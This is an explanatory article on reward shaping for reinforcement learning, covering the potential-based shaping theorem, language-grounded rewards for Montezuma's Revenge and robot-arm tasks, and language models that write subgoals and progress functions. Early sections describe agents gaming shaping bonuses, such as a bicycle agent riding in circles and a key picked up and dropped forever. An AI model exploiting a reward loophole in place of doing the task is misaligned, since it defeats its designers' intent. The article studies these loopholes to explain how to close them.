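# Language-model-generated potential functions and heuristics for reinforcement learning

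## What is reward shaping, and where does a language model come in?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers have used it to play Atari games from raw pixels and to make simulated humanoids run. The agent tends to need a lot of practice, especially when the reward arrives only at the very end of a task. The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds extra reward for steps that look like progress. For a long time, a person had to design these extra rewards for each new task. Large language models, which are programs such as GPT-4 that learn from huge bodies of text and can produce prose and code on request, can now supply them too, as can vision-language models, which also accept images.

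Hints can do harm, because an agent that finds an easy way to collect the extra reward may stop doing the task. In 1999, three researchers showed how to add hints without changing which behaviour is best, and much of the work with language models builds on their result.

### States, returns and values

The vocabulary is standard, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out at book length. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The environment responds with a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for picking. One attempt from beginning to end is an episode, and the return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, each one shrunk according to how late it comes:

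return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so reaching it sooner gives a slightly higher return. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and V* and Q* stand for these optimal values. Given Q*, an agent can act optimally by taking the action with the largest Q* in every state.

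Real agents have to estimate all this from experience. A few algorithms for doing so recur in the work on language models:

- Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) and after each step moves it a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy itself, in deliberately small steps, and learns only from what the current policy has just done.
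- SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a policy and a Q function side by side, reuses old experience, and favours policies that stay somewhat random.

Shaping requires no change to any of them. Wherever the algorithm would use the reward r, it uses r plus the extra.

### Why sparse rewards are slow

A sparse reward is zero except when the agent succeeds. It is appealing because it specifies the goal and leaves the method open. Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) point out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that, in principle, a reward needs to do nothing more. In practice, designers often add hints about how to do the task, because without them the agent may never stumble on the goal.

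*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) works through the standard illustration, a combination lock. The agent must take the good action H times in a row. Any bad action ends the episode, and the only reward comes at the end of the chain. Until its first success, the agent has seen only zero rewards, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another and is in effect guessing. With two actions per step, the chance of guessing right is 1 in 2ᴴ, or about one in a thousand for ten steps and one in a million for twenty. The common method of ε-greedy exploration, which mostly takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one, does not help, and its losses grow exponentially with H. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a similar chain and compares the chain's early training signal to that of Montezuma's Revenge,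 an Atari game known for the same problem.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, describe the problem that all failed attempts have the same return, so an agent that nearly succeeded learns no more from the attempt than one that walked into a wall. When an attempt does succeed, the agent still has to work out which of its many steps mattered.

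### A hint that backfires, and the fix

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Murphy's example is a soccer player who is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it, let go and touch it again. In both cases, the agent gains reward in one part of a loop and loses none in the rest, so it can keep collecting reward by repeating the loop.

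Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, closed the loophole by charging for the way out. They assign every state a number Φ(s), its potential, for how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. The shaping reward works roughly like changes in altitude on a walk. Climbs add to the total, descents subtract from it, and the net change depends only on where the walk begins and ends.

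The proof is a cancellation. Suppose an episode runs through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The discounted sum of all the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the opening bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that follows it, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels the next one, and so on down the line, the way a telescope folds up. Only the two ends survive. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the result for episodes that end:

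shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The designer removes the middle term by giving the final state a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, the term goes to zero anyway because γⁿ does. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions can't change because it depends only on the starting state.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) apply the same step to the Q function in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. The shaped Q*(s, a) equals the original Q*(s, a) minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of the actions or the optimal policy, a property called policy invariance. Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the identity holds for any policy. So a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best on the shaped task falls exactly 0.1 short on the original. Ng and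 colleagues also proved a converse, that without further knowledge of the task, any other kind of added reward may change the optimal policy.

The γ in the shaping formula must be the agent's own discount factor. The potential may change during training, which matters when a language model keeps changing the value it assigns to a state, but Devlin and Kudenko's proof uses each state's potential at the time the agent visited it. The same value must be added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves, or the terms no longer cancel.

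### A key, a door and a goal

Suppose a task has four states: start, holding key, door open, and goal. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The potential Φ is 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0 for these states in order, with 0 at the goal because the episode ends there. Another designer uses no potential and instead gives the agent a bonus of 0.3 each time it picks up the key and 0.3 for opening the door.

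| Move | Task reward | Task reward + potential-based shaping | Task reward + direct bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → holding key | 0 | 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27 | 0.3 |
| holding key → door open | 0 | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.3 |
| door open → goal | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 |
| holding key → start (dropping the key) | 0 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0 |
| **Return for finishing directly** | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.38 |
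| **Return for picking up and dropping forever** | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |

With the potential, the direct route has a discounted return of 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.81. The return is the same without shaping, when the agent receives a reward of 1 on the third step. The potential adds reward at the first two steps and subtracts the same discounted amount at the last. Picking up the key and dropping it again gives 0.27 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0, however often the agent repeats it.

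With the direct bonus, an agent that goes straight to the goal collects 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.38, while one that picks up the key every other step forever collects 0.3 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.3/0.19 = 1.58. So the optimal policy under the bonus is never to open the door, and a better learning algorithm would only learn that policy sooner.

Shrinking the bonus below about 0.24 would make finishing the better choice here, but that threshold depends on γ. With γ = 0.99 it falls to about 0.02, too small to guide the agent much. To use direct bonuses safely, a designer has to know every loop in the environment and how long each one takes, which potential-based shaping doesn't require.

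The same numbers can also be used directly, so that the agent receives Φ itself as the reward at every step. This happens when someone uses a model's rating of a state as the reward. If the agent is allowed to stand still, it picks up the key, opens the door and stays in the doorway, collecting 0.6 per step for a total of 5.7, whereas finishing would earn it 1.65. When the same 0.6 is used as a potential, the agent loses 0.06 for every step it stays there. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) explains that a potential-based reward depends on the change in a quantity, while a direct reward depends on its current level, and that any direct reward term that rates states can be used unchanged as a potential.

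### What the proof leaves open

The proof does not cover learning speed. Suppose the designer of the key task had mistakenly given holding the key a potential of −0.5. Picking it up would then give a reward of −0.45, opening the door would give 1.04, and the total for the direct route would still be 0.81. The optimal policy would not change, but a beginner would be discouraged from picking up the key and may well learn more slowly than with no hint. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) also note in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* that a poor potential can lengthen training.

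The ideal potential is V* itself. In the key task that means 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the three states before the goal, and each correct move then pays exactly zero while each mistake pays less (dropping the key costs 0.17). The agent need only look one step ahead. Yet even this can fail. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-learning agent the perfect potential on a 25-by-25 grid with a single goal in the far corner. When its Q estimates all started at 1 or all at −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. From 1, every action the agent tried looked worse than the ones it had not tried, so it had to go through them all. From −1, whatever it happened to try early looked good and it stuck with that. Starting at zero worked quickly, though the agent took much longer to become steady, and starting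 a hundredth away from zero cured that too. (Starting values and potentials are close relatives: Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding Φ as shaping has the same effect as adding it to the initial Q estimates.)

The same 2025 paper points out that fine-grained potentials can penalize small improvements because of the factor γ. At γ = 0.9, moving from holding the key, with potential 0.3, to a state with potential 0.32 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.32 − 0.3 = −0.012, although the agent has made progress. At γ = 0.99 the same step gives about +0.017, so fewer improvements are penalized, but small enough ones still are whenever γ is below 1 and the potential is positive.

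Another gap between theorem and practice is that large neural-network agents often fail to reach the optimal policy in reasonable time because of function approximation, exploration settings and other factors, as noted in the humanoid benchmark. The guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since two agents with the same optimal policy can have quite different policies when training ends.

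The theorem also doesn't fix a flawed task reward, because shaping preserves whatever behavior that reward makes optimal. If the environment gave a reward of 1 for touching a door when the designer wanted the agent to pass through it, the shaped agent would still learn to touch the door, perhaps sooner. Müller and Kudenko similarly point out that the incentive to end in the goal state has to come from the task reward, because a potential cannot create it.

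### Where Φ comes from

The designer wants a function that resembles V*, but V* is what the agent is supposed to learn. For a toy problem, a person can guess it. Klassen's slides describe the potentials that Ng and colleagues used on a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and goes as intended 80% of the time. An agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per move, so a reasonable estimate of the value is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent must collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, which makes five legs in all. The estimate is then −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t, where n is the number of flags collected and t is a guess at the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly.

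The formula is neat, but its author has to know the agent's coordinates, how unreliable the moves are, which subgoals exist and in what order they come. Experimenters know all of this for a grid they designed themselves. For a robot arm that sees a kitchen through a camera, there may be no variable that records how far open the drawer is, and someone has to build one before writing a potential that uses it. Müller and Kudenko's 2026 paper aims to remove this expert labour.

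A language model can supply ordinary knowledge about tasks, for example that keys open doors and that the agent should fetch the key before trying the door. It can write a plan (get the key, open the door, walk to the goal), and Φ can then count the finished steps, with values such as 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Or it can write code, such as a short function that reads the state and returns 0.3 if the agent is carrying the key. A person or a script can also show it a state and ask for a score, or show it pairs of states and ask which is closer to the goal, then fit a small network to many such comparisons and use the network's output as Φ. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, in which a model wrote code, compared stretches of behaviour or suggested goals, and turned each kind of answer into a potential.

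The theorem suits a language model, which is cheap to query and often right but not dependable. If the model's output is used as the reward, its mistakes become part of the task. Müller and Kudenko argue in the 2026 paper that inaccurate answers only reduce the speedup if the output is used as a potential instead, so they settle for small, inexpensive vision-language models. Their claim about the speedup is a bit generous, since a wrong answer can make learning slower than with no help, as in the example of the key with a potential of −0.5. They are right that the optimal policy stays the same, though, and a wasted training run is a much smaller loss than an agent that has learned the wrong behavior, such as riding in circles.

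The model also has to be able to interpret the state, which in most environments is an array of numbers or pixels. Zhang and colleagues relied on text captions of what the agent had done. Someone must write the program that produces these captions, and it is hard to say what a useful caption would be for low-level robot movements. Müller and Kudenko instead send the vision-language model pairs of camera images and a one-sentence description of the goal.

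## How were written instructions turned into shaping rewards before large language models?

Before language models could write plans or rate screenshots, researchers who wanted to guide an agent with written advice had to link the words to the environment themselves, a step called grounding. Most early attempts used the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a room of ladders, ropes and a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points.

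### Paying an agent to follow a list

Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent a list of commands such as "Climb down the ladder" and "Get the key", and a small bonus each time it completed one. To detect when a command had been completed, they trained a neural network on 15,000 frames recorded while they played the game through several times. They labelled the frames with whichever of 18 commands they satisfied, using code that located objects on the screen. The network learned to turn two successive frames into one ten-number vector and a command into another, so that the dot product of the two was positive if the frames satisfied the command and negative if they didn't. During play, a positive dot product triggered the bonus and moved the agent on to the next command.

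After 10 million frames the agent scored 500 points, while seven published algorithms without instructions had scored between 0 and 76. After 60 million frames it scored 3,500, compared with 2,500 for the best entry on a public leaderboard. Kaplan and colleagues conceded that the comparison was uneven because only their agent had instructions, which amounted to a walkthrough of eight rooms. Another group's agent, which had a bonus for exploring but no instructions, had already scored 6,600 in its best run, though it trained for 100 million frames.

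The bonus was added directly to the agent's reward and never subtracted later. Because the list only moves forward, the agent could not collect the same bonus repeatedly, the way the bicycle rider did by circling. A direct bonus can still pull an agent away from the best behaviour, as probably happened in a trial on another Atari game, Breakout. Kaplan and colleagues rewarded the agent for keeping its paddle under the ball and penalised it for losing a life. This more than tripled the score early in training, but the ordinary agent caught up after 36,000 iterations and was ahead by iteration 100,000. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that following the ball is a poor strategy once the ball moves faster than the paddle.

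Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) applied a similar design to the strategy game StarCraft II in *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands*. They mapped commands and goal states into a shared space and reported better results than with traditional reward shaping.

### LEARN: comparing an instruction with the buttons pressed

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the fixed vocabulary. They cut 2,708 three-second clips from recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge and paid crowd workers to describe them in their own words. This produced 6,870 descriptions, including "climb up of the laddar and go the left" and "RUN STRIGHT TOWRADS LADDER".

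Their network, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), never looks at the screen. It receives the instruction and a list of how often the agent has used each action so far in the episode. If the agent has spent 20 steps pressing left ten times, jumping left five times and doing nothing five times, the list contains 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for those actions and zero for the rest. The network then estimates the probability that this mix of actions and the instruction belong together. The potential is

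Φ = P(related) − P(unrelated)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so Φ runs from −1 for a certain mismatch to 1 for a certain match. Suppose the instruction is to jump over the skull while going left, and the mix above gives P(related) = 0.8, so Φ = 0.6. With γ = 0.99, if the next jump to the left raises Φ to 0.65, the agent receives 0.99 × 0.65 − 0.6, or about 0.04. If it then moves right, Φ falls and the agent loses what it gained.

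The test had 15 tasks, each with a fixed starting point and goal and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Each task had three descriptions, and the researchers trained ten agents on each description for 500,000 steps. Agents with language rewards completed their task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times for agents without them. The agents with language rewards reached 903 completions after 358,464 steps, about 28% sooner. Language rewards significantly improved performance on 11 of the 15 tasks and worsened it on one.

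The averages somewhat overstate LEARN's benefit because the tasks differ enormously in difficulty. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023), in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, plotted some of the tasks separately. On task 4, the agents reached nearly 12,000 successes with LEARN's rewards and about 6,000 without. Averaged over 15 tasks, that difference accounts for about 400 of the 626 extra successes in the overall average. On task 6, the LEARN agents had only about 90 successes. The count of eleven improved tasks is therefore better evidence than the 69% rise in the average.

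### A potential that depends on the past

The original theorem assumes that Φ is a function of the state, but LEARN's Φ depends on the agent's past actions. Two agents on the same rung of a ladder can therefore have different potentials because they pressed different buttons on the way there. In a supplement to the paper, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney handled this by treating the history as part of the state.

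Let h be the record of actions up to the present. The agent's situation is then the pair (s, h), and Φ is an ordinary function of that pair. The extra rewards cancel as before, and the optimal values become

shaped Q*(s, h, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(h)

The history h is already fixed when the agent chooses its next action a, so subtracting Φ(h) doesn't change which action is best, just as subtracting Φ(s) didn't. The action does affect the next potential, but that potential is subtracted one step later, which cancels its effect. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) makes the same argument for potentials that depend on the history of visited states.

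One condition for potential-based shaping to preserve the optimal policy concerns the end of the episode, where a term γⁿΦ is left over unless the designer sets the last potential to zero. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent dies on step 20 after a mix of actions that fits the instruction well, so that Φ = 0.9. The leftover term adds 0.99²⁰ × 0.9, or about 0.74, to its return. An agent that reaches the goal on step 100 with Φ = 0 gets only 0.37, because discounting shrinks its reward of 1. The agent would therefore do better by following the instruction and dying early than by finishing the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) proves that a potential can depend on almost anything in the past as long as this last term cannot influence the choice of action. Its comparison of earlier methods credits LEARN with preserving the optimal policy only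 in tasks that do not end, but LEARN was tested on tasks that do.

The other condition is that the agent must be able to see the history, but many agents see only the last few frames. Suppose an agent often arrives at the foot of a ladder, sometimes with Φ = 0.6 and sometimes with Φ = −0.2. The total shaping reward still to come differs by 0.8 between these visits, but the screen looks the same, so the agent's value estimate can only reflect the average. If the agent learns from complete returns, this only adds noise. If it relies on its own estimate of the next state's value, as Q-learning does, the error is systematic. An action that raises Φ above the average is rewarded for the full increase, but the estimate subtracts only the average Φ. The agent therefore learns to favour actions that match the instruction, which the theorem was supposed to rule out. Adding the action frequencies to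 the agent's input would remove the problem.

### From button presses to pixels

Counting actions works when there is a short list of them, but a robot arm moves by continuous amounts in several directions. *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) therefore compares the instruction with video of what the robot has done, taken from three camera positions. An image network processes each frame, and a recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order, summarizes the frames. A second recurrent network summarizes the instruction, and a final set of layers turns the two summaries into a score.

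They used 13 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a window or turning on a tap. For each task they made 100 scenes with objects in random places, and crowd workers wrote 520 descriptions in all. To build mismatched examples, they usually paired a video with the description of another object in the same scene, because otherwise the network could have learned merely to check that the named object was present.

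The training target also changed. A video cut off after a fraction l/L of its length now had a target score of l/L if it matched the instruction and −l/L if it did not. Very short clips had targets near 0 because they showed too little to judge. This comes closer to measuring progress than LEARN did, since the score should rise as a matching attempt continues. The score, computed on all the frames so far, served as Φ, so this potential also depends on history.

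Goyal and colleagues tested the method only on the 16 of 39 test scenes where Meta-World's hand-written rewards significantly outperformed a sparse reward, because they considered the other scenes too easy or too hard to be informative. Adding language rewards to the sparse reward significantly improved performance. Adding them to the hand-written rewards raised the average number of successful episodes from 79.4 to 126.9 (p = 0.034). The researchers took this to mean that the hand-written rewards were poorly tuned.

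They also removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered, always on top of the hand-written rewards:

| Version | Average successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rewards only | 79.4 |
| Full model | 126.9 |
| Only the last frame, not the whole video | 133.5 |
| Word order ignored | 138.3 |
| Frame order ignored | 78.4 |
| One camera instead of three | 100.4 |
| Trained to classify matches, not to predict the l/L score | 102.0 |

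The model did as well or slightly better when it was given only a single frame, so in these tasks the potential had little need for the history that complicates the theory. It did equally well with the words in any order. When Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly each word affected the score, "green" and "button" had the most influence in "push the green button", and the verb had a strong effect only with objects like the window, which the robot can either open or close. The network was mostly identifying the object named in the sentence, which was enough with one instruction and a handful of objects on a table.

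In 2023, Cao and colleagues returned to using video for Montezuma's Revenge, with LEARN's annotations. They argued that button counts discard the order of events and the state of the game, so LEARN could not use an instruction like "Go towards the key". Their version takes 15 evenly spaced frames from each clip and passes them through a pretrained image network. The instruction goes through BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a sentence into numbers but is not built for conversation. Both networks stay frozen, and only the layers that compare their outputs are trained on the clips.

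Their agents averaged about 1,760 successes over the 15 tasks, against about 1,500 for LEARN and 800 to 850 without language. Task 4 again accounts for roughly half of the gain over LEARN, with 14,000 successes against nearly 12,000. Surprisingly, the new network was less accurate than LEARN at judging whether a clip and a sentence matched, the task it was trained for, scoring 67% against about 82%. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to LEARN's separate training on the game. If so, accuracy on short clips of human play is a poor guide to how much a potential helps an agent, because the agent spends most of its early training doing things no human player would do.

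### What held the approach back

All of these methods needed labelled examples from the environment in which the agent would learn. LEARN's descriptions are publicly available in Goyal's code release, *rl-learn*, but they describe Montezuma's Revenge and are of no use for a different game. To film PixL2R's 1,300 scenes, Goyal and colleagues trained a separate agent for each one with Meta-World's hand-written rewards, even though language was meant to spare people from writing such rewards. They noted that human demonstrations would also have worked. The stated aim of Goyal's dissertation proposal, *Using Natural Language to Aid Task Specification in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, is to let non-experts specify tasks. A non-expert could write the instruction, but somebody else had to collect the clips first.

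The other problem was that an agent can match much of an instruction without getting closer to the goal. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, examined this in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. They added language rewards to a stronger agent than earlier studies had used, one that also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. One version used a network trained on LEARN's annotations. The others used an artificial judge that was given the correct route for each sentence, so the researchers could control exactly what it rewarded. The learning score is higher when an agent wins earlier and more often.

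| Language reward added | Learning score | Training runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Artificial judge, full matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Artificial judge, half reward for partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Artificial judge, partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Trained network | 0.069 | 16.7% |

In the hardest case, the last sentence of the instructions was to walk through the door on the left. An agent whose judge did not account for the order of the sentences kept heading for the door, which is close to the starting point, without first fetching its key. The agent could therefore never leave the room, even though its behaviour matched the sentence well.

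Huang and colleagues present their language reward as potential-based, but the settings they list clip it to between 0 and 1. A potential-based reward has to be negative when the potential falls, so their agents in effect received a direct bonus for partial matches. The experiment is strong evidence against that kind of bonus. It is weaker evidence about LEARN, whose agents lost reward when the match got worse, though a potential that rises as the agent approaches a locked door would also send an untrained agent the wrong way.

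A better potential would have to reflect that the key comes before the door, which is knowledge about the task rather than about how well a sentence fits a clip. The networks of this period had only a few thousand clips to learn this kind of knowledge from. Later researchers could use models that had already learned it from text and images and could judge a state without annotated clips.

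## What can a language model write before training starts?

A language model can supply task knowledge, such as the fact that an agent needs a key to open a door, once before training. A researcher describes the task, saves the model's response, and trains the agent with no further queries. Consulting the model while the agent plays requires many more calls. ELLM, a 2023 method that rewards an agent for reaching goals suggested by a language model, typically needs millions of them, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues.

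Before training starts, a language model can write either a program, which can itself be the potential function, or a plan, which someone must still turn into one.

### Plans for small grid worlds

Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, asked four models for plans at two levels of detail. For three small rooms from BabyAI, a set of grid worlds, they described the room in words, square by square, and asked for every turn and step. For three larger grid games, Household, Mario and Minecraft, they asked only for the subgoals in order. The prompt for these games was a formal file listing each high-level action, the facts that must hold before it, and the facts it changes.

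They also tried adding a verifier, a program that encodes the rules of the game. The model then proposes one action at a time. If the action is illegal, the verifier rejects it and prompts the model again with a reminder of what it has already tried, up to five or ten times per step depending on the game.

Although the rooms are small, only two of the twelve pairings of model and room produced a plan that reached the goal without the verifier. These were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in the room without obstacles. With the verifier, eight pairings did. The table gives the average number of actions in those plans.

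| Room (with verifier) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 20 | 4.3 | 13 | 15.7 |
| Lava to avoid | 16 | 13.3 | no plan | 20 |
| Key and door | 15.2 | no plan | no plan | no plan |

The verifier only checks that a move is legal, so a model can keep turning left and right without being stopped. Some models repeated legal but useless moves until their allowance ran out. GPT-3.5 took 20 actions to cross the empty room with the verifier, compared with five without it.

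Ordering subgoals was much easier. Claude Haiku got every subgoal right in all three games on its own, and the verifier never helped the two models below. The figures are the fraction of subgoals reached, averaged over three runs.

| Game | Claude Haiku alone | Claude Haiku with verifier | Llama 3 8B alone | Llama 3 8B with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
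| Mario | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Minecraft | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

In Minecraft, by contrast, GPT-4o made no progress alone but reached every subgoal with the verifier. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that some models do better when they write the whole plan at once than when they choose one step at a time. The task was also easy, because the file states that the agent can't climb the ladder without both keys. A careful reader or an ordinary planning program could work out the order of steps from the file. Bhambri and colleagues concede this, but argue that language models would apply in many places where such planners don't.

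All four models are old, and a current one would have little trouble with a nine-square room. The result on how a bad plan affects learning is more lasting.

### What a partial plan is worth

To use a fine-grained plan, Bhambri and colleagues gave a potential to each pair of state and action on it, and none to anything else. Since this Φ depends on the action as well as the state, they used a variant of the shaping formula called look-back advice:

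F = Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ

A list of subgoals can define a potential function Φ, equal to the number of subgoals on the list that the agent has reached so far.

Each condition had five agents. In the small rooms, complete plans helped most in the room with the key and the door, somewhat less in the room with lava, and not at all in the empty room, which agents learn quickly anyway. Incomplete fine-grained plans did not help as hints. In the larger games, agents with a complete subgoal list learned much faster than the others, but agents whose list contained only one correct subgoal, out of four or five, still learned faster than agents with none.

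An incomplete list of subgoals can guide an agent better than an incomplete step-by-step route. Half a route may end at a square of no particular importance, and because moves in these worlds sometimes don't go as intended, the agent can leave the route and get no further guidance. Every successful attempt has to pass through a correct subgoal, so rewarding the agent for reaching the first key brings it closer to the door even if the model left out the door.

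Two details weaken the evidence a little. First, in the larger games, each subgoal the agent reached also reduced its rate of random exploration, by a factor of 0.995. A longer list therefore changed how the agent explored as well as its rewards, and some of the speedup may come from that. Second, the formula for counting subgoals is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with no γ, although the agent's discount factor was 0.99. In a game where the agent could pick up a key and drop it again, it would gain 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 on every round trip, a loophole that including γ would close. The omission is probably harmless here, because the agent can only move in four directions and cannot drop anything.

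### A stage number for every recorded state

*STO-RL* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used ordered subgoals for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and never acts during training. The prompt to ChatGPT 5.0 contained the task and a description of the environment, which for the mazes was a map divided into cells. The model returned the subgoals in order and a function that assigns any state a stage number k, from 1 to the number of subgoals.

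The potential combines the stage with the clock:

Φ(s, t) = −(t/T) × (1/k)

Here t is the current step and T is the step limit. Suppose T = 100 and the agent is in stage 1 at step 40, so that Φ = −0.4. If it is still in stage 1 one step later, Φ is −0.41, and with γ = 0.991 the shaping reward is 0.991 × (−0.41) + 0.4, or about −0.006. If it has moved to stage 2, Φ is −0.205 and the shaping reward is about +0.197. Gu and colleagues prove that the shaping reward is negative for any step without progress as long as γ is greater than (T − 1)/T, so they chose 0.991 for a limit of 100 steps. They then replaced every recorded reward with its shaped version and trained IQL (implicit Q-learning), a standard offline algorithm, on the relabeled data.

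In two simple grid worlds, every method tested found the shortest path every time, and STO-RL just needed fewer training iterations. The harder tests were two mazes in which the agent pushes a ball with continuous forces. In the U-shaped maze, STO-RL succeeded in 68% of attempts, compared with 49% for the recorded attempts, 47% for the best competitor, which learns its own subgoals, and 24% for plain IQL. In the larger maze, STO-RL reached 55% and plain IQL 17%, but simple imitation of the recorded actions, given the same subgoals from ChatGPT, reached 58%. With 100 test attempts per method, the gap between 55% and 58% is too small to separate the two. The subgoals therefore helped a great deal in the larger maze, whether used through the potential or through imitation.

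Gu and colleagues also say that their agents find shorter routes. The evidence is thin in the U-shaped maze, where the average attempt took 195 of the 200 permitted steps. It is better in the larger maze, where the average was 381 steps, compared with 407 for imitation.

The potential depends on something the agent can't see, as with LEARN's record of button presses. The maze agent observes its position and velocity but not the time, yet the same spot in stage 1 has a potential of −0.1 at one moment and −0.4 later.

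Four models wrote subgoals for the larger maze. Dead ends sometimes misled ChatGPT 5.0 and DeepSeek-R1, but all four models got the order mostly right, and the success rates stayed competitive. This fits Bhambri and colleagues' finding about partial lists.

### Code that measures progress

A count of completed subgoals doesn't change during most of the agent's steps, which it spends moving from one subgoal to the next. Code can provide a signal during these steps by measuring the agent's progress within the current subgoal. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write such code in a single exchange. They call the method PRM4RL.

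The prompt describes the environment as a set of Python classes, listing for example the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal. It then adds a sentence about the task and asks for three things:

1. A list of subtasks, each a verb and a noun, such as "grasp object".
2. A function Ψ(s) that returns the number of the subtask the agent is on. It is a chain of if-statements that test whether each subtask is complete.
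3. A function Φ(s) that returns the number of finished subtasks plus a fraction between 0 and 1 for the current one.

For the task with the key, the door and the goal, a sketch in the same style might look like this:

```python
def psi(s):                     # which subtask is the agent on?
    if s.door_open:
        return 2                # walk to the goal
    if s.has_key:
        return 1                # open the door
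    return 0                    # fetch the key

def phi(s):                     # how much of the task is done?
    if s.at_goal:
        return 0.0              # the episode ends here
    k = psi(s)
    target = [s.key_pos, s.door_pos, s.goal_pos][k]
    part = 1 - distance(s.agent_pos, target) / s.max_distance
    return (k + part) / 3
```

Suppose the longest possible distance is 10 squares and the agent is carrying the key, four squares from the door. Then k = 1, the fraction is 0.6 and Φ = 1.6/3, or 0.533. Moving one square closer raises Φ to 0.567, so with γ = 0.99 the shaping reward is about 0.03. If the agent instead drops the key onto the next square, Φ falls to 0.3 and the shaping reward is about −0.24.

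PRM4RL does not divide by the number of subtasks, so its Φ goes up to 3 or 4. *Grana* (2026), which estimates a robot's progress from camera images, does divide, so finishing six of nine subtasks and half of the seventh gives 6.5/9. In both, misidentifying the current subtask shifts the estimate by at least one whole subtask.

The reward for each step in PRM4RL is

R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + I(s′) × bonus

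where I(s′) is 1 if the new state counts as success and 0 otherwise. The last term is the sparse reward, and the rest is ordinary potential-based shaping, so the usual proof applies. (The paper also restates Wiewiora's result about initial Q values.) The agent receives one more form of help. A small language model converts the text of the current subtask into a vector, and the agent sees this vector along with the state.

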